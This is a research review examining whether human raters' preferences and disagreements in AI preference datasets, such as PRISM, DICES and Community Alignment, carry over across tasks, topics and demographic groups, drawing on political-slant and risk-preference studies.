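People may agree more when they think about others, but much of the drop in disagreement comes from ties. Among people who chose one answer or the other, the share of pairs on opposite sides falls only from 54% to 44%. With 14 people, even that could easily be chance. Repeating the calculation on all of the roughly 1,000 prompts would give a much firmer result.

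The order of the questions could still distort the comparison between personal and world rankings. Participants always gave their personal ranking first, and 8 of the 14 then gave the same ranking for the world. Some of them probably thought the answer they liked was also best for the world, while others may have copied their first ranking to save time. If people disagreed equally on both rankings across the whole dataset, the fixed order could be the reason. A new study should have half the participants rank for the world first.

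A researcher could test whether disagreement rises with importance by correlating each prompt's share of opposing pairs with its average importance rating. With about 1,000 prompts, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09. The importance ratings should come from one random half of a prompt's raters and the disagreement rate from the other half, because people's views can affect how important they find a question. For example, three of the four people who called the beef question very important preferred B to A, compared with three of the other ten. Someone who looked only at the people who cared most might find them unusually united and conclude that high stakes bring agreement.

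The researcher would also need to account for the topic and for how different the answers are. She could then check whether the same person departs further from the majority on questions that person considers important than on other questions. This would mostly mean comparing "very" with "somewhat" important, since participants rarely chose "not important".

### What people want from a contentious answer

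Hitzig and colleagues studied why people prefer one answer to another. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Many of the criteria conflict. For example, in one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

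These conflicts don't prove that people disagree, because one person may want both an objection and a calm tone, and each criterion was rated only by the person who added it. The criteria show that people judge contentious answers partly by ordinary standards. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted data, examples of real trials, and a short introduction to the idea. They also wanted the model to present both sides, which matters much less in a recipe.

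In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, and the researchers scored the same answers by the crowd's criteria. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, both among people who had helped to write the criteria and among newcomers. The scores matched the crowd's average order in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore predicted the crowd better than individuals, but this would happen whether individuals differ in their values or just answer inconsistently. The comparisons were also close, since all the answers to a prompt were versions of one popular answer.

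### When the answers are too alike

CoVal's questions were contentious by design, whereas Zhang and colleagues used ordinary questions to look for differences in values. Before collecting Community Alignment, they surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their 60 prompts included requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast and help talking to a parent.

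Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the international World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each prompt, people chose among four answers: one from each end of the dimension, a balanced one and a model's default. The researchers scored the two ends as 0 and 1 and the balanced answer as 0.5, then averaged each person's choices, leaving out the default.

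In every country, the scores clustered around the balanced midpoint, but many people leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers conclude that people within a country differ substantially, but some of the spread must be chance. Each person saw only 20 prompts, or about seven per dimension. If people ignored values and picked randomly among the designed answers, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so they would also cluster around the midpoint and spread in every direction. Correlating people's scores on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences between people.

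The researchers also tested 21 AI models on the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered. Each model's score averaged over more prompts than a person's did, which would make the models' scores less scattered even if models and people were equally varied. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

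This similarity is why Zhang and colleagues used deliberately varied answers in Community Alignment. They showed how much the variety matters for training by using an AI judge that favoured one set of values equally strongly throughout. Training new models on the judge's choices between PRISM's original answers barely moved them towards those values, because the answers differed too little for the choices to reveal what the judge favoured. When the judge chose between deliberately varied answers instead, models fine-tuned on its choices beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

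Low disagreement in a dataset may therefore reflect the options more than the people choosing between them. But people can also disagree often when the answers are similar. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike models' answers are, 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests and often disagreed about which was better. As with close pairs of summaries, disagreement can be high even when the data contain almost nothing about values.

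Community Alignment's 3,603 raters completed a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, so the dataset should be much better than PRISM for testing whether one person's preferences are consistent.

### Where liberals and conservatives agree

Several large studies have asked Americans about the politics of models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes one by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which more than 10,000 people judged the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, and Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

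In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports on a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five models, and Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did in every model. The two parties mostly agree on the direction of the slant but differ over how strong it is.

People can notice a slant without disliking it. In the later round, Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher in quality than Democrats did, and the reverse was true for left-leaning answers. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This could be partly circular, because people may call an answer slanted when they dislike it.

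Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* by deciding in advance which side an answer would take. They recruited 7,434 Americans, asked each person for their position on four of 20 issues, and showed them one answer on each of the four. Some answers argued for one side, some gave a paragraph to each side, and others were what a model wrote by default. Participants rated their approval on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1.

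| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Politics divides people more when the answer takes a side. Suppose the two sides are equal in size and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for this scale. A gap of 0.27 between the sides would then explain about 20% of the variation in approval. The gap of 0.12 for GPT's default answers would explain 4%, and the gap for balanced answers would explain almost nothing. Gaps on some issues are larger than these averages, but people on the same side evidently differ a great deal too.

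On most issues, people approved of a balanced answer only slightly less than one that took their own side. The average drop was less than 10%, but it was 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these two drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote that the question of school vouchers did not have two sides.

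The wording of the question also matters. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower than answers that took their side. People seem able to prefer an answer that agrees with them while recognising that another is about as fair. CoVal's two rankings might differ in a similar way, with people less divided over what is best for the world than over what they personally like.

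People's preference for balance may also depend on whether they have a balanced option. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

Political labels predict people's positions better on some issues than on others, so even within politics, a difference between groups on one issue may not hold on another. Stray and colleagues found that the main division was between liberals and conservatives, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to it, and many people held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

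### Do everyday ratings show the same divisions?

Political disagreement seems to follow everyday tastes in part, but divisions over values mostly don't show up in ordinary ratings. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study praised answers for clear structure and useful examples and criticised others as boilerplate. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that PRISM participants favoured well-reasoned, nuanced answers in everyday conversations, and did so more strongly in controversial ones. A rater who likes thorough summaries may therefore also like thorough political answers, although an average preference can't show that the same people hold it in both settings.

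Similar overall rates of disagreement wouldn't show whether disagreement on low-stakes tasks predicts disagreement on high-stakes ones either. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), raters gave differing scores for helpfulness on 86.2% of answers and for sensitivity on 84.5%. But about three people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any difference counted as disagreement. Three people choosing scores at random would differ 96% of the time, so this measure makes it hard to tell whether one question is more divisive than another.

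The evidence on groups gives the team less reason to expect everyday preferences to predict disagreement over contested values. The World Values Survey found large differences between countries on questions about God, abortion and national pride, and Inglehart and Welzel derived their two dimensions from those differences. Zhang and colleagues used the same dimensions to design answers to everyday prompts, but people's choices were distributed similarly in all five countries. The everyday ratings alone would not have revealed the national differences. The comparison is indirect, because different people answered the two surveys, but it is the closest available test of whether divisions over contested values also appear in everyday choices.

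Asking people directly about their values may not help much. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 700 people from four Asian cultures and found that value questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in concrete situations. Priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Everyday ratings record people's values even less directly than questionnaires do, so they will probably be worse at predicting these priorities.

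Neither of the largest datasets here can test the link for individuals. Stray and colleagues note that Community Alignment has no political prompts, and their own study has no everyday ones. The team could run a small test with its own materials by choosing Reddit posts about religion or politics and writing two equally accurate summaries of each, one sympathetic to the poster and one not. If raters split over these summaries as they do over political answers, summary ratings could be useful after all, but the team would have to collect new ones.

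## Is a rater who is unusual on one task unusual on another?

Very few studies have directly tested whether a rater who is unusual on one task is unusual on another, and none appears to have asked the same people to judge both summaries and refusals. The closest studies compare a person's everyday conversations with their controversial ones, or their views on one policy with their views on another. There is much more research on risk-taking, where economists and psychologists have long studied whether people who are cautious in one part of life are cautious in others.

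### Lasting tastes in PRISM

PRISM is the best place to start because its participants had unguided, values-guided and controversial conversations. Chen and colleagues applied their mixed model to the scores for 29,347 answers and found lasting differences in the weight people put on refusal language (standard deviation between people 0.12) and on length (0.17). Refusal language includes disclaimers such as "as a language model" as well as refusals such as "I am unable to answer".

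People disagree more about whether refusal language is good or bad than about whether length is. An increase of one standard deviation in refusal language, measured among answers to the same prompt, lowered scores by an average of 2.1 points out of 100, but this effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If these effects follow a bell curve, about 27% of people score answers with more refusal language higher, other things equal, compared with about 9% who score longer answers lower.

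A lasting taste is useful to the team only if it is fairly steady from one conversation to the next. The mixed model also estimated how much one person's weights vary between conversations. For 10 of the 12 features, this variation was at least as large as the variation between people. From the two estimates we can work out how strongly a person's true weights in two conversations would correlate if nothing blurred the measurement:

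$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2_{\text{person}}}{\tau^2_{\text{person}} + \tau^2_{\text{conversation}}}$$

Here τ_person is the standard deviation between people, and τ_conversation is the standard deviation between one person's conversations.

| Feature | Between people | Between one person's conversations | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.50 |
| Refusal language | 0.121 | 0.131 | 0.46 |
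| Coherence | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.28 |
| Density of names and numbers | 0.085 | 0.124 | 0.32 |
| Lists and headings | 0.076 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Cautious wording | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.23 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.002 | 0.156 | 0.00 |

Only the first five of the twelve features show statistically clear differences between people after correction for multiple tests. The perfect correlation for lists is not credible, because models of this kind often estimate a small variance as zero. The differences between people on cautious wording could easily be chance, which is disappointing because a taste for caution is one of the likelier links between summaries and refusals.

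Someone who habitually writes long prompts could appear to prefer long answers, because answer length matters more when the prompt is long. When Chen and colleagues controlled for prompt length and type of conversation, the spread in length weights stayed at 0.17.

Participants' written comments also suggest that a taste for length carries over between conversations. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations put less weight on length in later ones. For a person one standard deviation above average on such requests, a typical increase in length added about 0.7 fewer points than the average of 5.6. Oddly, requests for shorter answers didn't predict the weight on length in the same conversation, perhaps because people complain about length when even their favourite answer is long. The text-matching rules used to find requests for shorter or longer answers caught only about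 a fifth of them, so the true link could be stronger.

### From everyday to controversial conversations

The average participant judged answers differently when the topic was controversial. A typical increase in length raised scores by 1.7 points more in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, while relevance to the question counted for 1.4 points less. A typical increase in refusal language lowered scores by 1.2 points less, which the overall averages suggest is a drop from roughly 2.7 points in unguided conversations to 1.5 in controversial ones. The effect of cautious wording didn't clearly change.

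The smaller penalty makes sense because a chatbot that says it has no personal opinions is irritating when someone wants a recipe, but many people would accept that reply to a question about abortion.

A shift in the average doesn't show whether the same raters remain harsher than others. Suppose Ana takes off 6 points for refusal language in everyday conversations and Ben takes off none. If both become 1.2 points more tolerant in controversial conversations, Ana takes off 4.8 and Ben adds 1.2, so Ana is still much harsher. But if Ana instead takes off nothing and Ben takes off 3.6, the average penalty also falls by 1.2 points, even though Ben is now the harsher rater.

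Chen and colleagues don't report how a person's weights in unguided conversations correlate with the same person's weights in controversial ones, but their estimates suggest that at least some tastes for length and refusal language probably do carry over between conversation types. A participant with two conversations of each type has 15 possible pairs of conversations, 12 of which mix two types. If tastes never carried over from one type to another, only the other three pairs could match, and lasting differences between participants could account for at most about a fifth of the variation in weights. In the mixed model, their estimated share is 50% for length and 46% for refusal language.

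The study neither shows nor rules out transfer from everyday to controversial topics. The matches could come mainly from pairs that include a values-guided conversation, with almost no match between unguided and controversial conversations. The shares also depend on the mixed model's assumptions.

Researchers could learn more from the same public data by using a mixed model to estimate the covariance between people's weights in unguided and controversial conversations.

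### Does a concern for safety show up in ratings?

Before they talked to any chatbot, PRISM participants rated how important it was that AI models give safe answers that don't risk harm. Their ratings varied considerably, with an average of 81 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. Participants who gave safety a high rating would plausibly prefer answers that advise caution or suggest seeing a professional.

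Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who prioritised safety gave more weight to cautious wording. A one-standard-deviation rise in the priority someone gave to safety, relative to their other priorities, raised that weight by 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.17. The estimate was almost the same in controversial conversations as in the others. People who prioritised safety may have minded refusal language slightly less, but that result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

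The measure of caution may be the problem. The researchers counted phrases such as "be careful", but participants didn't seem to find answers with more of these phrases any safer. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who prioritised safety favoured the models that others found safe (0.88 points, with a standard error of 0.27). So a stated concern for safety carries over to ratings, but counting cautious phrases doesn't detect it. The team could likewise miss cautious summary raters if it tried to find them by counting hedges in the summaries they chose.

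The models that participants found safe also tended to score well on everything else, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the match between priority and quality mattered. They paired each priority with a different quality, for example a concern for safety with a model's reputation for creativity. The average effect across the seven priorities fell from 0.93 to about zero, so people seem to reward the particular quality they say they value.

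### How much does knowing the person help?

The team would ultimately want to predict a rater's next answers from their past ones. Chen and colleagues tried this within PRISM, where the task stays the same. Their basic pooled model picked the higher-scored of two responses 65.8% of the time. They then added several kinds of personal information, one at a time.

| Change to the basic pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
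|---|---|---|
| Add the person's comments in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's liking for particular AI models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's own weights on the features | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the person's stated priorities | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

For every 1,000 pairs of answers, the most useful personal information yields about one more correct prediction, a gain of 0.13 points, while the better pooled model yields 11 more. The gain from personal information is also far below the one-point minimum suggested earlier for the direct study. If a person's history helps this little on the same task, it will probably help even less on a different one.

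PRISM's limited data on each person is part of the problem. A contractor who compares summaries for months leaves a much longer record than six conversations. Chen and colleagues saw no clear improvement as the number of earlier conversations grew, but few participants had more than five, so the data can't show whether hundreds of judgments would help.

Personal weights slightly improved predictions of scores, but not of which answer someone would prefer. That is a small advantage for a team that collects scores or safety verdicts, but reward models mostly learn from preferences between answers.

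### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own past ratings. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, about two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

All four models were versions of Meta's Llama. The first was the ordinary model, and the second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third trained on the same ratings but also learned a short code for each person to fit that person's choices. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

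Participants held conversations in PRISM's three original categories and in a new one, emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote one opening message, saw four answers and picked the best. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and scored each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Picked after the first answer | Score after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
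|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from other people's ratings. Personal codes added 1.5 points to the average score, about a quarter of the total gain over the ordinary model. When participants ranked the models after the conversation, the personal and pooled versions came first equally often, within the margin of error.

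Even the 1.5 points may not all come from personal tastes. The two versions had slightly different training objectives, which could make one a little better for everybody. Giving some participants a model with a stranger's code would be a simple check, but the experiment didn't do this. The gain doesn't seem to come from length, since both trained models gave first answers of about 355 characters.

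Emotional wellbeing is the most interesting category for the team because the PRISM training data didn't include it and bad advice could do real harm. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that the trained models' advantage over the ordinary one was any smaller in this category. Preferences that most people share therefore seem to carry over to this new topic, but it is less clear whether individual preferences do. With only a quarter of the data, the margin of error on the gap between the personal and pooled versions would be about ±2.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

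The experiment also gives some evidence that participants' preferences were stable. In 2023, participants wrote a short statement of how they wanted an AI to behave. When they saw it again in 2025, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although daily chatbot use in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. Fewer than half edited the statement, and most edits were small.

Their ratings may still have been less stable. People easily agree with something they wrote earlier, and nobody scored the same answers again after two years. People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to how they weigh features such as length, as Chen and colleagues found. The personal model's small advantage is some evidence that tastes from 2023 persisted, but only if it came from the personal codes.

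Participants weren't very consistent even within a single session. In the same conversation category, they ranked their highest-scored model first only 69% of the time.

### Healthcare, cameras and apartment buildings

Participants in PRISM and PRISM-X chose their own questions, whereas *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 people the same three topics: universal healthcare, surveillance cameras, and zoning rules that would allow bigger apartment buildings. Participants filled in questionnaires and had long interviews with a chatbot. The researchers then gave AI models part of this material and asked them to predict the rest.

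The model had to make two kinds of prediction. One was to infer a participant's view, such as whether they thought more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The other was to predict the participant's position and reasons after a hypothetical change, such as a 10 to 15% fall in rents. Predictions of the second kind counted as correct if they came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

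To test for transfer, Li and colleagues gave the models a participant's interview on one topic and asked them about another. The table compares the results with those from other kinds of information.

| What the model received | Views, GPT-4o | Views, Qwen | Responses to a change, GPT-4o | Responses to a change, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 77.2% | 63.1% | 59.0% |
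| The person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 55.8% | 44.6% | 33.1% |
| A stranger's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Only the person's demographic details | 58.5% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-4o predicted a person's views no better from their interview on another topic than from demographic details, and predicted their responses to a change only 5 points better. Qwen predicted a person's answers better from a stranger's interview on the topic in question than from the person's own interview on another topic. In all three lower rows, both models did worse than always giving the most common answer, which was right 66% of the time for views and 58% for responses to a change.

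These results don't show that people are inconsistent, because the models may have missed a principle that the person applied to every topic, or copied irrelevant details from the interview. With only 54 people, the smaller differences between rows could also be chance. The test does show that finding a person's general outlook in one interview and applying it elsewhere is hard, even for a model that can read everything the person said.

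Li and colleagues argue that transfer works, citing results for four people. They report that GPT-4o always did best with an interview on the same topic, next best with one on another topic, and worst with no interview, but their averages include ties. For one person, GPT-4o predicted 92.3% of views correctly with an interview on either topic. For another, it predicted 30.0% of responses to a change correctly both with an interview on another topic and with none. Each person had only 5 to 13 questions about views, so one answer could change a score by many percentage points. The four cases suggest that transfer can happen, but they can't show how common it is.

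One participant said in an interview that worry about crime led them to oppose cheaper apartments and support police cameras. Someone who knew the reason for the first view could have guessed the second. But the participant also wanted less government in healthcare and housing, and someone who took this as a general distrust of government would have guessed wrong about the cameras.

Research on toxic comments also points towards specific attitudes. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for rater characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three parts of a dataset and reports only two: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular comment, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. General attitudes and moral values didn't predict the ratings in all three parts. The result is partly circular, because someone who wants a comment removed has nearly called it toxic already.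 Still, it gives the team little reason to expect a general personality measure to predict who will object to a particular answer.

### Insurance, pensions and gambles

Risk-taking is a useful comparison because researchers have measured it in the same people across several settings, sometimes with their own money at stake. In standard economic models, each person has one attitude to risk that applies everywhere. Many psychologists argue that people have almost no such general attitude. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues tested both positions in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, using real choices by employees of a large American company.

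Each employee made five decisions about insurance, including health and disability cover, and one about how to invest pension savings. The researchers asked whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one decision also did so in the others. The working-paper version of *How general are risk preferences?* reports that the choices have something in common, and describes the general component among the insurance choices as substantial. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice better than detailed demographic information did.

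The link between insurance and pension choices was much weaker. Einav and colleagues estimated that at most about 30% of employees made choices consistent with a single attitude to risk across all six decisions. This supports a limited form of the person claim, in which people's tendencies carry over between decisions, but less so as the decisions become less alike. If so, how strictly a rater judges political content in DICES should predict how strictly they judge medical content better than their judgments of Reddit summaries would.

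Similar formats may explain part of the pattern. All the insurance decisions involved choosing more or less cover from an employer's menu, whereas the pension decision involved dividing savings between investments. A person who always takes the middle option, or the most expensive one, would look consistent across the insurance menus whatever they thought about risk. This is partly why the direct study needs the same answer formats for summaries and refusals.

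Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale*, asked people about financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks, and found that they weren't consistently cautious or bold across these areas. Much of the difference came from how dangerous or rewarding an activity seemed to them, and less from how they felt about danger itself. Two raters could likewise be equally cautious and still disagree about a question on picking locks, because one imagines a burglar and the other a hobbyist.

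Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond money* that later research found more in common between areas. For *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking shared a general factor, meaning that those who called themselves bold in one area tended to do so in others. This factor was stable over six months in a smaller group and was related to real habits such as smoking. But these descriptions correlated only weakly with people's choices in laboratory games.

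A survey of how cautious raters are could therefore give consistent results for years and still be a poor predictor of which answers they pick. In PRISM, what people say also differs from what they reward. If the team wants to predict raters' judgments about refusals, it should probably start from their other judgments and use questionnaires as a supplement.

Unlike these comparisons, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) raised the stakes while keeping the decision the same. People chose between safer and riskier gambles. Multiplying the prizes by 20 or more made people far more cautious when the prizes were actually paid, but changed their choices little when the prizes were hypothetical.

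As with the controversial conversations in PRISM, a change in the average doesn't show whether the most cautious people at low stakes were still the most cautious at high stakes. The result does show a weakness in comparing raters, whose stakes are imaginary, with employees who are affected by the insurance they choose.

Raters who read that an answer is for a hospital leaflet may therefore judge it much as they would judge the same answer for a quiz. Their verdicts in the two conditions would then correlate strongly, and the researchers would report excellent transfer, even if the same people would be far stricter with a real patient in front of them. In the direct study, researchers ask raters how much harm a bad answer could do, but raters could notice the danger without letting it affect their verdicts. To test whether this happens, the researchers could compare the ratings with decisions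 by people who would face consequences for a mistake, such as pharmacists who must sign the leaflet.

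## Do group labels, value profiles or trained models carry over between tasks?

The team would have to pay the people who rated summaries again to have them also rate refusals, but it could instead reuse something it learned from their summary ratings. It could note which demographic groups disagreed, describe what each rater seemed to value, or train a model to spot answers that divide people. Any of these would save money only if it still worked on refusals.

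### Do the same groups disagree on different tasks?

Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN partly to find out how a rater's background affects different kinds of task. In it, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, 459 answered questions about a passage of text, 257 rewrote office emails to sound more polite, and 506 rated the politeness of emails. These counts sum to the dataset's 1,484 raters, so apparently nobody did more than one task. POPQUORN can therefore test the group claim but not the person claim.

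The table shows how far groups differed on average when they judged the same items. An asterisk marks a gap that wasn't statistically significant.

| Group | Offensiveness, 1 to 5 | Politeness, 1 to 5 | Accuracy of answers, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic, compared with Asian | −0.41 | +0.06* | −0.15 |
| White, compared with Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
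| Women, compared with men | −0.02* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Aged 25–29, compared with the youngest | −0.19 | +0.29 | +0.01* |
| Aged 60–64, compared with the youngest | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00* |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05* | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Race and age mattered on all three tasks (some age groups not shown here did better at answering questions), and education mattered on two. The paper's main text does not include this analysis for the rewriting task.

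The pattern within each trait changes between tasks, so knowing which traits matter isn't enough to predict how groups will differ. Compared with the youngest raters, people aged 25 to 29 found comments less offensive and people aged 60 to 64 found them more offensive, yet both groups found emails more polite. Across all ten age bands, the gaps in offensiveness and politeness ratings correlate at about 0.01, so the age pattern for emails doesn't help predict the one for comments.

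The gap between Black and Asian raters looks more consistent, because it is nearly the same size on both rating tasks. But a high score means more offensive on one scale and more polite on the other, so a group whose members tend to pick higher numbers would produce this result without being any more sensitive to offence or courtesy.

Many of the gaps could also be due to chance. Like the models of rater traits in PluriHarms, these models treated each person's 50 ratings as independent evidence. If raters' average offensiveness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each age band has about 26 people, the gap between two bands would have a standard error of about 0.14, more than half the size of several gaps in the table.

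A second comparison comes from *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026). Their model, DiADEM, learns how much weight to give each demographic trait when predicting who will disagree about an item. They trained it on DICES, which covers chatbot safety, and VOICED, which covers political offence. Race and age were the most influential traits on both.

This match at the top of the two rankings is weaker support for transfer than it seems. Both tasks ask whether something is objectionable, so neither resembles judging a summary. The rankings also don't show the direction of differences between groups, so age could come first on both tasks even if older people flagged more chatbot answers than younger people did but fewer political comments.

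### How much do groups explain?

Even the trait that ranks first can explain very little. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DICES, POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, and D3CODE, a set of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who judged the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups.

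Even closely related tasks can divide people to different degrees. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found many polarising items in two datasets of toxic comments and hate speech, but few in DICES. DICES has more than ten times as many raters per item, which could explain some of the difference.

Wang and colleagues also trained language models on one of their three datasets and tested them on the other two. Some models received only the text, while others also received each rater's demographic details. Adding these details slightly lowered balanced accuracy on individual ratings, from 57.2% to between 56.1% and 56.6%, where chance is 50%. But it improved predictions of the share of all raters who would find a text offensive, reducing the mean squared error from 0.150 to 0.088 in the best version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned something about groups that carries over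 between datasets.

Part of that improvement may have nothing to do with groups. A model given only the text predicts the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its predicted share of "yes" answers is always 0 or 1. If 40% of raters find a comment offensive, predicting "no" for everyone gives a squared error of 0.16. Predicting "yes" for a random 30% of raters gives an error of only 0.01, without using any information about them. Repeating the test with shuffled demographic labels would show how much of the improvement depends on the correct labels.

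Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They trained a language model to predict individual ratings on five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. For raters already in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding a code identifying each rater improved them much more. For new raters, neither addition improved on predictions from the text alone.

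The demographic details had helped mainly with raters who had an unusual combination of traits. If the data include only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID code would, and the model can learn her habits. So the model had mostly learned about individuals rather than groups. The team could apply this to refusals only if the same people rated them and their habits carried over.

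### Describing a rater in words

A rater's past answers should be more informative than a demographic label, and a plain-English description of them might be easier to reuse than a code. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short account of the values behind them, called a value profile. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this profile, and tested it on people it hadn't seen in training.

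To measure how much a profile keeps, they compared the second model's average prediction error, *L*, when it received no information about the person, the profile, or the past answers themselves:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{answers}}}$$

For example, if past answers reduce the error from 0.90 to 0.80 and the profile reduces it to 0.83, the profile keeps 70% of the useful information. Sorensen and colleagues report shares above 70% on all four of their large datasets. If past answers add little information, a profile can keep most of that information and still predict poorly, so these shares don't mean that profiles explain 70% of the differences between people. One of the four datasets has no human raters, because the researchers counted each value, right or duty as a rater. The other three cover political opinions, hate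 speech and, in DICES, safety.

Profiles usually predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except in the political survey, where party and ideology are highly informative. In DICES, assigning each rater to the closer of just two profiles kept 60% of the useful information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm, which fits the earlier evidence that DICES raters differ a lot in strictness.

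In their main experiments, Sorensen and colleagues wrote and tested each profile within one dataset, so the results don't show whether a profile carries over to other tasks. The profiles reflect the questions in each dataset. In PRISM, some described people who like simplicity, and others described people who like nuanced, comprehensive answers. These profiles don't include whether the person thinks a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. A language model could still predict the person's view, perhaps by reasoning that someone who likes full answers would want one here too. That prediction assumes, without testing, that the person's preferences carry over between tasks.

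Researchers could partly test this with PRISM by writing each participant's profile from the unguided conversations and checking whether it predicts that person's choices in the controversial ones better than a stranger's profile does. They would need to pool many participants to detect a small effect, since Sorensen and colleagues found their PRISM results noisy with only about 8,000 comparisons from 1,400 people.

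Profiles could also help with the item claim. When the researchers simulated a crowd of raters with 100 profiles, the simulated agreement on an item was related to the real agreement but explained less than 20% of its variation. Many items had only about five raters, which made the real agreement rates noisy, so the profiles may do somewhat better than this figure suggests.

### Reward models that predict a spread

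An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which is why it can't distinguish a hesitant crowd from a divided one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a range of opinion instead. Their main version treats people's scores for answer A as a bell curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and does the same for answer B. The difference between the two scores then follows

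$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

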